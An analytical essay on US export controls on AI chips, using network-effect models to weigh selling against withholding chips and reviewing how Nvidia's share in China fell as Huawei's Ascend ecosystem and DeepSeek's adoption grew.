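*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) defines how strategic a good is as the product of its importance, externality and nationalization. Importance is the good's economic or military value. An externality is a gain or loss that buyers and sellers don't take into account because it falls on others. Nationalization is the degree to which that gain or loss favours one country over its rivals. This definition is stricter than the usage of officials, who often call a good strategic when they only mean that it is important.

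Because the formula multiplies the factors, a good that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. Machine guns are essential to an army, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so they need no special attention from the state. Basic medical research has large externalities, but rivals share the benefits.

Private buyers of AI chips may spend too little on backups, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a foreign government cuts off a country's supply of AI chips. A cutoff would cost the companies that use the chips $400 million and the rest of the economy another $1.6 billion. The companies would pay up to $20 million a year for a backup that avoided the loss, but it would be worth up to $100 million a year to the country.

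Ding and Dafoe describe three ways such externalities arise. Some industries have barriers to entry that build up over time, and strong network effects are an extreme case. American supercomputer makers, for instance, used their early market share to develop unique software libraries, and by 1993 they had 85% of the European public-sector market. Other goods, such as nineteenth-century railways, benefit the whole economy in ways their makers can't charge for. A good can also be strategic because it has few suppliers and no easy substitute. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, and a British blockade then cut Germany off from them.

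Computer chips have all three properties, which can call for opposite policies. Ding and Dafoe give the example of chipmaking equipment. American companies had about half of the world market, so refusing to sell could hurt China. But the industry needs large sales to fund its research, and European and Japanese competitors might take the lost orders. With AI chips, Huawei is the competitor that stands to gain.

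### How network effects change the case for export controls

In the simplest argument for export controls, the exporting country gives up some revenue, its rival loses something it can't replace, and the exporter's other customers are unaffected. But when a product has network effects, withholding it from a rival also affects those other customers, because the product's value to them depends on how many others use it.

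Suppose users with a share m of the market lose access to chip A and all adopt chip B. In the earlier model, a remaining user who stays on A gets b(1 − m), while one who moves to B alone gets d + bm − s. A lone user therefore moves if d > b(1 − 2m) + s. Critics estimate that as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue comes from demand linked to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), so let m = 0.2. Also let s = 0.3.

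| Threshold for choosing B | b = 0.8 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing user, before the cut-off | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Existing user, after the cut-off | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| New user with no old programs, before | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| New user with no old programs, after | 0.48 | 0.24 |

With b = 0.8 and d = 0.6, existing users stay on A even after the threshold falls from 1.10 to 0.78, but new users choose B instead of A. So the exporter is most at risk in countries that are only now building their first large data centres. With b = 0.4, existing users leave as well.

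This matters only if B is good enough and its maker sells it abroad. The example assumes that B is better than A by 0.6. If B were worse by 0.2, nobody outside the blocked country would switch to it, and at b = 0.8 even new users wouldn't choose B until it had 62.5% of the market. A maker that can barely supply its own country won't win many foreign customers either.

The share m may also be much smaller than China's share of sales. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's newest chips may use older ones, use gaming cards or rent chips in another country, in which case its engineers keep writing CUDA. Rules that close these routes further limit China's access to computing power but also push more developers towards Huawei.

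Network effects make withholding more harmful to the rival too. If B is worse by 0.2 and b is 0.8, a user's payoff falls from 0.80 to −0.34 when it has to move to B with the other blocked users. Of the 1.14 it loses, 0.20 comes from the worse chip, 0.30 from the switching cost and 0.64 from the smaller network.

### Selling so that developers stay on American technology

Huang argued for years that Nvidia should be free to compete in China. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. He has said that China has about half of the world's AI researchers, and his main concern was that they build on American technology. He also had a commercial interest in the sales.

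David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, measured success in AI largely by market share, with the United States winning if most of the world runs on American chips and models. He warned against handing Huawei the whole Chinese market because the company could use the revenue to compete abroad. In July 2025, Howard Lutnick, as commerce secretary, wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology, while holding back the best ones.

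The plan to sell weaker chips works well in the model if Chinese users consider only their own interests. Suppose B is worse than the ordinary version of A by 0.2, and the version of A sold in China is worse than the ordinary one by q. With b = 0.8 and s = 0.3, a lone user stays on A as long as q is below 1.3, so even a very poor version of A would retain that user. If all Chinese users, who make up 20% of the market, moved together, they would still gain only if q exceeded 1.14, because they would leave most of A's network behind. But the Chinese government can organise such a move anyway, and may accept the loss for the sake of independence.

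Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better hardware from Nvidia. If so, Nvidia will find it difficult to lock in Chinese customers, because their government wants them to switch to domestic chips.

The argument for selling chips to a country is stronger if it has no chip industry to protect. In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports programme. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, networking, models and applications, and the government helps with diplomacy and finance. David Fogel of the Commerce Department called it a race that America had to win. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that the programme drew 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected.

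By mid-November 2026 the department had chosen its first 33 packages, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). Companies could apply for support with particular foreign deals from 30 November. The department is also setting up a centre to act as the main gateway for such exports, which the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order has substituted for "artificial intelligence" in American government documents.)

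A programme like this does little if the buyers would have chosen American chips anyway. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue without it. If the government spent $10 million on each of the 33 packages and only a quarter of them depended on its help, each additional deal would cost $40 million. In the model, support is most useful for new buyers who are close to choosing B.

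### Withholding because computing power is scarce

Supporters of export controls are more worried about what China could do with the chips in the next few years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that building AI that is better than nearly all humans at nearly everything would take millions of chips, and that controls could determine whether China got them. A year later he compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Amodei has a commercial interest too, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and needs scarce chips itself.

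The American government gives similar reasons for its latest controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, warns in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. The rule exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat.

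The shortage of chips strengthens the case for withholding them. While packaging and memory are scarce, selling a chip to a Chinese customer may delay an American customer's order. In 2025 some members of Congress proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers offer their advanced chips to American customers first. Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip exports in much the same way as it can block arms sales.

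Researchers at think tanks such as the Institute for Progress and the Council on Foreign Relations have also argued that Nvidia's sales wouldn't stop China from building its own ecosystem. China adopted its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan in 2015, seven years before the first broad American controls on AI chips. In their view, imports would give Chinese AI companies extra computing power until Huawei was ready to replace Nvidia.

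Much depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose Chinese companies make 40 units of computing power this year and could import another 60 each year. If imports continue, domestic output grows by 40% a year. If they stop, customers have to buy at home, and the extra revenue raises growth to 60%. (These are invented figures.)

| Year | New computing power if the US sells | New computing power if it withholds |
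|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 116 | 64 |
| 3 | 138 | 102 |
| 4 | 170 | 164 |
| 5 | 214 | 262 |

In the table, withholding chips reduces China's annual supply for four years and increases it from the fifth. China's cumulative supply overtakes what it would have been with sales in the sixth year. Someone who expects the next three years of AI development to be decisive could accept the table and still favour controls, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades could use it to argue for selling.

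Supporters of controls would dispute the extra growth, however. They think manufacturing equipment limits Chinese output much more than demand does, and the United States also restricts exports of that equipment. If output grows by 40% a year either way, withholding chips leaves China with 60 fewer units every year.

### Countries that depend on someone else's chips

Most governments have no leading chip to sell or withhold. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the United States and China "producer states" and all others "dependent states". It cites an estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI. The article is mainly about access to AI models, but much of its argument also applies to chips.

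In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it temporarily disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

Chips that a country already owns are harder to take away than access to a model. They keep working if the supplier cuts the country off, although the owner may lose repairs, software updates and the next generation of chips. Computing capacity is growing more than threefold a year, so missing one generation is a serious loss.

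Some countries have already had reason to worry about their chip supply. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips countries such as Poland, Switzerland and India could import. The American government dropped it before it took effect, but the rule of November 2026 requires licences for exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if exporters meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips to Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian company would need, which encourages Malaysians to rent computing power instead of buying chips. American technology may spread just as widely, but Malaysia will have less control over it.

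Buying from Huawei would replace dependence on American chips with dependence on Chinese ones. It could also cause trouble with the United States, which warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world might break American export rules. A supplier from either country could tamper with its products before delivery, which Ding and Dafoe call the "poisoned-chalice logic".

Woodward and Rogoyski think very few countries can train leading models alone. They suggest several cheaper protections, including negotiating guarantees of access, running models on computers inside the country, using models that anyone can download and sharing computing capacity with neighbours. Software that runs on more than one maker's chips is the obvious addition to this list. A country that has already ported its programs can switch suppliers at almost no cost, so a threat to cut off its usual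 supply is less effective.

Cutting off chip sales gives other countries a reason to find substitutes. In World War I, Germany kept fighting after losing its Chilean nitrates because it had learned to make synthetic nitrogen. If many countries find substitutes for Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's network effect will weaken, and so will the leverage that Washington gets from it.

### The American rules from 2022 to 2026

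American export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Date | American decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that exceed limits on both TPP and link speed | Blocks the A100 and H100. Nvidia designs the A800 and H800, with slower links |
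| October 2023 | No more link-speed test, and a new limit on performance per area of chip | Blocks the A800 and H800. Nvidia designs the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries | Never enforced |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | H20 sales stop |
| May 2025 | Government announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule | No full replacement |
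| July 2025 | Government lets H20 sales resume | China discourages purchases |
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales to approved Chinese customers | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access, and licences for five more countries | Nvidia has stopped H200 sales |

The rules became stricter until early 2025. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the long-term direction as clear despite the interruptions. But decisions on particular chips went back and forth. For example, the government reversed its halt on H20 sales after only three months (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

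Allowing H200 sales was a much bigger concession. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, it reduced the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. These figures imply that the best chip China could legally buy became 6.7 times as powerful, which matches the difference between the H20 and the H200. In return, the American government took 25% of the sales by routing the chips through the United States and charging a tariff.

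Few H200s reached China at first. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Yet in July 2026 he told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

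By then, China's own import restrictions were a large part of the obstacle to sales. In August it began allowing H200 imports case by case, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. American licences reportedly allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. The sales made up only 2% of the company's data-centre revenue.

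The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers chips outside China. Data centres in any country now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already provide this much have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The government will decide on applications case by case. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

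In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the same government still promises to promote the adoption of American chips worldwide for legitimate business. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which suggests that the Commerce Department had lost some control over the policy.

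The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by between $44 billion and $62 billion, or 10% to 14% of the latest quarter's annualised revenue. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, expects orders for newer chips to make up for the loss. If she is right, the shortage will hide much of the commercial cost of withholding chips.

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia named Kress interim chief executive. Five days later she announced that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China, and the company created a board committee on national security and export controls. Huang was back as chief executive by 30 November and was due to testify before Congress that week (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). His return made it less clear that Nvidia had ended its campaign to sell to China.

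His return makes another push for sales more likely, though Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January assumes no H200 sales to China. Any new sales would need Beijing's approval as well as Washington's. The comment period on the November rule runs until 19 January 2027, and cloud companies have good reason to ask for a higher threshold.

### Factual questions behind the dispute

If the United States sold AI chips freely to China, the effect would depend on how many Beijing let in. If Beijing kept turning most of them away, sales would do little to keep Chinese developers on CUDA or to strengthen Chinese AI. The US decision on whether to sell would matter far more if Beijing opened the market.

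The effect of the controls also depends on whether they keep the best chips from Chinese companies. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, thinks the training may have happened in data centres abroad. If so, the controls before November 2026 had neither denied Chinese companies the best chips nor driven their developers away from CUDA, and the results of those years would be a poor guide to what strict controls would do.

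The effect of withholding chips also depends on whether demand or manufacturing capacity limits Huawei's output. If Huawei can already sell every chip it can make, losing Nvidia as a competitor won't help it much. If it has spare capacity, or if guaranteed demand persuades its suppliers to build new factories, withholding American chips will make its output grow faster.

The risk to Nvidia's position abroad depends on whether Huawei can export large numbers of chips that foreign buyers want. Repeat orders from private companies would be stronger evidence of this than sales to governments as part of a political deal. It would also help to know how often foreign users of Huawei's Ascend chips write software that other foreign users need, since that is how a Chinese ecosystem would spread.

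It is less clear how much the United States gains when foreign developers use its chips. Nvidia certainly gains revenue. But the improvements these developers make to PyTorch on Nvidia's chips often help Huawei's users too, so Ding and Dafoe would give such improvements a low score for nationalization. Better CUDA libraries favour Nvidia more. The case for selling is strongest if most of the benefit comes from work that favours Nvidia, and if the United States can use other countries' dependence on its chips without driving them away.

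## What export controls have done to China's chip ecosystem

China is the only large market where many buyers have had to do without Nvidia's best chips, so it offers a rough test of the two views of Nvidia's lead. If network effects and switching costs hold customers, Chinese companies should have stayed on CUDA for as long as they could, even on weaker or smuggled chips, and found it hard to switch. If Nvidia just sells the best product, they should have left once Huawei's chips were better than those Nvidia could offer them. By late 2026 Chinese companies were moving inference to Chinese chips, but had moved much less of their training. The test is rough because the American and Chinese governments strongly influenced which chips these companies bought.

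### Nvidia's falling share

Huang said Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Several analysts give conflicting figures for later periods.

| Period | Nvidia | Huawei | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | about 95% | – | Huang's own figure |
| 2025 | 54% | 28% | A 2025 estimate |
| 2025 | about 40% | about 40% | Bernstein, an investment research firm |
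| First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | Shipments counted by IDC |
| 2026 | 8% | 50% | Bernstein's forecast |

IDC's shipment counts give the best comparison over time because they come from one source. According to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. That implies it shipped about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. Over the same period, Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nvidia went from shipping about four times as many accelerators as Huawei to 1.2 times as many. Huawei's gain was about half as large as Nvidia's loss, but nine of the 11 Chinese makers IDC tracks also shipped more.

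Bernstein's forecast of 8% is hard to reconcile with these counts. Even if Nvidia shipped nothing in the second half of 2026, the year's total would have to reach 8.5 million chips for its 678,000 to be 8%. IDC's figures imply a market of about 2 million in the first half. Bernstein may be measuring something else, such as revenue, or leaving out chips that reach China unofficially.

It is also unclear which chips Nvidia was selling. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC didn't say which products make up the 34%, or whether they include the B200 and B300, which Nvidia isn't allowed to sell to China. Kessler told Congress in July that H200 exports had been minimal, so most of the 678,000 chips were probably either weaker than the H200 or brought in by unofficial routes. If they were all H20s, they would equal only about 100,000 H200s by the American performance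 measure, and Huawei could have supplied more computing power than Nvidia while shipping fewer chips.

None of these figures separates training from inference. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese makers had more than half of the market by July, but that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

### Programming an Ascend chip

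Each core of an Ascend chip has a unit that multiplies matrices, a unit that handles simpler operations on rows of numbers, and an engine that moves data between memories. In CUDA, a programmer writes what one thread should do, and the GPU switches between thousands of threads so that some can work while others wait for data. In Ascend C, Huawei's kernel language, the programmer has to plan much of the data movement by hand.

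According to *AgenticCANN* (2026), which describes a system for writing Ascend kernels with AI, a programmer writing a kernel cuts the data into tiles small enough for a buffer on the chip, arranges for one tile to load while the chip processes another, and inserts commands that make each stage wait for the one before it. If a 200-kilobyte buffer is split evenly between loading and processing, a 10-megabyte table needs 100 tiles. If the programmer forgets a wait command, the chip may process a tile before all of its data has arrived.

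Most of CANN's parts have a counterpart in CUDA. *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training image-and-text models with Ascend chips, matches Huawei's aclNN library to Nvidia's cuDNN. HCCL does the same job as Nvidia's communication library, NCCL. The team still had to build its own training framework because simple adaptations of CUDA-based frameworks were expensive and slow.

Most outside developers use Huawei's chips through PyTorch and a Huawei plug-in, though Huawei also has its own framework, MindSpore. To serve language models, they use vLLM-Ascend, a separate program that replaces large parts of vLLM and supports only some of its features.

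By February 2026 Huawei had reportedly finished opening all of CANN except the compiler to outside developers. They can now read and repair Huawei's code, but *AgenticCANN* describes public code in Ascend C, Huawei's kernel language, as extremely scarce. AI struggles to write Ascend C kernels that compile at all, whereas with CUDA the main difficulty is making them fast. CUDA's advantage as training material for AI therefore looks larger against Huawei than against AMD, whose language resembles CUDA.

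### What one developer found

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) is the most detailed public account of moving to Ascend. Yu, a researcher in Shenzhen, ran two versions of DeepSeek's V4-Flash model on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One version graded other models' answers on safety and values, and the other answered questions about images.

Yu had to patch vLLM-Ascend in twelve places before both would work. Such bugs are hard to find. One produced wrong answers without causing a crash. The image model was too large for eight chips, and its design didn't allow a simple split across 16, so Yu put the first half of its layers on one group of eight and the second half on another. The model passes several parallel versions of its intermediate results from layer to layer, but at the handover between the groups, the software merged them into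 one and copied it, so the second half received identical copies. Huawei's reference set-up keeps all the layers on one group of chips, so its tests would never have caught this.

Other faults did crash the service, and their error codes revealed little about the cause. Yu added a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure. The grading service worked best with about four streams of requests. With six, dozens of requests piled up and total output fell.

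Both models eventually ran correctly. On a standard test of questions about images, the Ascend version matched or beat the reference version. Yu concluded that engineers' time costs more than the hardware, and that a small community and thin documentation add to the difficulty. One would expect this if part of a chip's value comes from other users who have already found the bugs.

The study is a limited measure of the gap with Nvidia because Yu chose models that use the least tested parts of the software, ran them on chips older than the 950 series, and reports no equivalent measurements on Nvidia's GPUs. Huawei may well have fixed several of the bugs since July 2026.

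### DeepSeek's move to Huawei

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on Nvidia chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had then tried to train a successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, with encouragement from Chinese officials. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept working with Huawei on inference.

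DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks of early access to V4 and gave American chip makers none, although it had previously worked closely with Nvidia's engineers. It released a preview of V4 in late April 2026. Huawei said that its full range of Ascend supernodes, which are groups of tightly linked chips, supported the new models, and that Ascend chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported. DeepSeek didn't say which chips it used for the rest. In February, an unnamed American official had said that DeepSeek trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips.

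This was close to what Huang had feared. On a podcast that month, he said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first, according to *DeepSeek Previews AI Model to Run on Huawei Chips*.

DeepSeek had not abandoned CUDA. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical paper, describes a new method for running mixture-of-experts models. The experts are on different chips, so the system has to send each token to the right chips and collect the results. DeepSeek's kernel splits the experts into waves and sends the tokens for the next wave while the chips compute the current one. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as doing the steps separately. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, but the version it published was for CUDA, so Nvidia's users benefited first.

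The method also reduces the disadvantage of slow connections between chips. According to the paper, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to keep communication from slowing down 6.1 trillion operations per second of computation. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second would need only about 163 gigabytes per second, and a faster link would add little.

Reports of a much larger commitment appeared in September 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a plan by DeepSeek to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a new data centre, equivalent to more than a quarter of the accelerators Huawei shipped in the first half of the year. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train models on them, although Huawei designed the chip for both.

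Later that month, DeepSeek and Huawei released open-source programming tools for Ascend, including libraries for calculation and for communication between chips. The tools build on CANN, according to Uko's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* (2026). The two companies also worked together on a supernode of 128 Ascend 950 chips. In AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026), DeepSeek recommends TileLang, which it calls simpler than CUDA, and says that an independent software ecosystem first needs a universal high-level language.

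These tools are complements that can start a network effect. DeepSeek paid for part of the work, and every other Ascend user can use it for free. But if Chinese developers write their kernels in TileLang instead of Ascend C, much of their code won't depend on Huawei either. In the earlier model, that lowers the network benefit b for everyone, and it does less to build a closed Huawei network than writing in Ascend C would.

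Some developers have also used Ascend chips for training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes using a large system of Ascend 910C chips to post-train the V4 family, which means refining existing models. The developers adjusted all the models' parameters and built an AI agent to tune the kernels. Post-training normally takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch, so this doesn't show that Ascend is ready for the largest training runs. Huawei said in September that it expected customers to use its systems widely for training in 2027.

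### Cambricon and the smaller makers

Cambricon, which began in 2016 as a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had 5% of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, had 7%, Baidu's Kunlunxin had 4% and Hygon had 3%. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported in June that Cambricon and Huawei were likely to dominate China's market for AI servers, but IDC's figures showed Cambricon still far from dominance.

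China's AI chip market is much less concentrated than the world's. Its HHI works out at about 2,040 to 2,100, compared with 4,820 for all accelerators worldwide, though the Chinese figure counts chips and the global one counts computing capacity. Having several suppliers makes more work for software developers, because a kernel written for one supplier's chips generally needs changes or a complete rewrite to run on another's. Hygon's software derives from AMD's ROCm, Moore Threads imitates CUDA, and Huawei and Cambricon each have their own kernel language.

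Popular models avoid this problem because every chip maker has a reason to support them. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that these three companies and Moore Threads had V4 running on the day of its release, which used to happen only with Nvidia. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, is trying to solve the problem with a common software layer called FlagOS. According to *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), the academy had V4-Flash running on more than eight kinds of chip within days.

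A common software layer helps small chipmakers most. In the earlier model with b = 0.8, counting only users in China, a Huawei user gets a network benefit of 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.22, and a Cambricon user gets 0.04. If half of the benefit came from software that runs on every chip, these benefits would rise to 0.51 and 0.42, and Huawei's advantage would fall from 0.18 to 0.09. Huawei therefore has less to gain from FlagOS than Cambricon does, which is consistent with Katz and Shapiro's finding about large and small firms.

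### Washington, Beijing and subsidies

American controls limited what Nvidia could sell in China, and Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chips that were still allowed. After Washington let H20 sales resume in July 2025, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chip. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had helped turn the officials against it. It also reported that China's internet regulator told large technology companies in September to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese chips. Beijing has also pursued an antitrust case against Nvidia over its purchase of Mellanox.

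The timing helps separate the effects of US and Chinese policy. From October 2022 to early 2025, US restrictions were the main obstacle to Nvidia's sales in China, and the company sold weaker versions of its chips there. It still shipped about four times as many accelerators in China as Huawei in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, Washington was licensing the far more powerful H200, but hardly any reached China, partly because Beijing restricted imports. When Beijing began to let some in that August, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200-generation chips in one quarter.

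This suggests that Beijing's restrictions explain a good part of the latest fall in Nvidia's share, but not all of it, since Washington also blocked H20 sales for three months in 2025 and never allowed sales of Blackwell chips. The two causes are linked, because Beijing would have had less reason to push companies off Nvidia's chips if Washington hadn't shown that it could cut off their supply.

Subsidies are the hardest cause to measure. In 2024 China set up the third phase of its national chip investment fund, with about $47 billion. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several local governments, including Inner Mongolia's, had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. If a Chinese chip needs 50% more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, a half-price rate makes its electricity cost 25% less than Nvidia's at full price. But a buyer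 who takes the discount may also be following official guidance, and the sale alone isn't enough to tell which of the two led to the purchase.

Under the theory of lock-in, a government that wanted to move a market would use guidance and subsidies. Official guidance coordinates buyers who, in Farrell and Saloner's account, are reluctant to switch unless others do, and subsidies compensate those who switch first. The shift to Huawei is therefore compatible with strong network effects. It shows that a determined state can overcome them, at a cost nobody has published, but is much weaker evidence of whether buyers would have switched on their own.

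The years before 2025 fit the lock-in view better, because Chinese buyers stayed with Nvidia even though it could sell them only weakened chips. But they may also have stayed because those chips were still better than Huawei's, or because Huawei couldn't make enough.

### Too few chips and too little memory

Huawei can't use TSMC or the most advanced chipmaking machines. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, so Akimitsu gives this step the highest possible HHI, 10,000. The Dutch government doesn't let ASML sell these machines to China. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, has to use older machines, which need more steps to print the same circuit and tend to produce more faulty chips. Since December 2024, the US has also limited sales to China by the three companies that make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

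Memory was the tighter limit in 2026. A shortage of high-end memory and other components was holding that year's output of Huawei's 950DT to several hundred thousand chips, according to 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026). If Huawei made 300,000 a year, DeepSeek's order alone would take more than six months of output, and it could take more than a year to fill because Huawei has other customers to supply.

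Huawei's Ascend 950DT was due in the last quarter of 2026 with 144 gigabytes of memory, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). That is more than double the memory of the Ascend cards that *MindVL* describes, whose 64 gigabytes had often been too little for very large models. Some analysts consider the 950 series roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200, which was by then two generations behind Nvidia's best.

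At least in 2026, Huawei's output was limited by how many chips it could make, not by demand, so keeping an Nvidia chip out of China mostly left a Chinese company without a chip and didn't immediately give Huawei another sale. Rui Ma, a China technology analyst, told the Associated Press in June that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply. DeepSeek was limiting the use of its V4-Pro service because it lacked computing power, and it expected to cut the price sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in volume.

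Huawei's shipments, however, are growing fast, by up to 90% in a year. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year, but IDC counted over 300,000 shipments in the first six months. The two figures may cover different products, and Huawei may have been selling from stock. Even so, the gap is reason for caution about official estimates of how many chips China can make.

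Software and manufacturing limit different kinds of work. Chinese developers now have usable software for inference with popular models, but not enough chips. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a leading model from scratch on Ascend chips suggests that more of those chips alone would not have been enough in 2025. Its decision not to train on the 950DT suggests that it still had doubts in September 2026, though it may also prefer to train on better chips that it already has.

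### Few exports so far

Huawei can hardly set a rival world standard without selling its chips abroad, and there is little sign that it sells many there. The September report on DeepSeek's order mentions only that Huawei was trying to export small quantities. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 Ascend chips, and the government withdrew the statement within days.

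According to Koh, a Huawei official said in September 2026 that the company wanted its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, to run every AI model in China and beyond. Huawei was reportedly bringing the chip's 2027 launch forward by several months. But as long as DeepSeek has to wait a year for its order, each chip Huawei exports leaves one fewer for Chinese customers.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei shipped only 2.9% of the world's new AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. In the earlier model, even with the weaker network benefit and a rival chip clearly better than Nvidia's, existing users began to switch only when the rival had a 12.5% share. Huawei's chip isn't better than Nvidia's, so its threshold would be higher.

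Chinese models could spread Huawei's ecosystem without many chip exports. Anyone can download DeepSeek's V4, and if the fastest version of such a model ran only on Huawei's Ascend chips, foreign companies would have a reason to buy them. So far they have little to gain, because V4 also runs on Nvidia's GPUs and DeepSeek published its new kernel for CUDA. It would be a worrying sign for Nvidia if DeepSeek released its next kernels for Ascend months before releasing them for CUDA.

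### China without the controls

Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed with full access to Nvidia's chips. China would still have had its own AI chip makers, since Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the broad controls, and Alibaba and Baidu had the same reasons as Google and Amazon to design chips for their own data centres.

Blaming export controls for all of Nvidia's decline in China could substantially overstate their effect. Nvidia had 65.6% of new computing capacity worldwide at the end of 2025, although most countries were not subject to controls. If its share in China had fallen from 95% to the same level, it would have lost 29 percentage points, nearly half of the 61 it actually lost. This comparison is crude because the Chinese figures count chips rather than computing capacity, and because Google had a long head start on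 any Chinese company.

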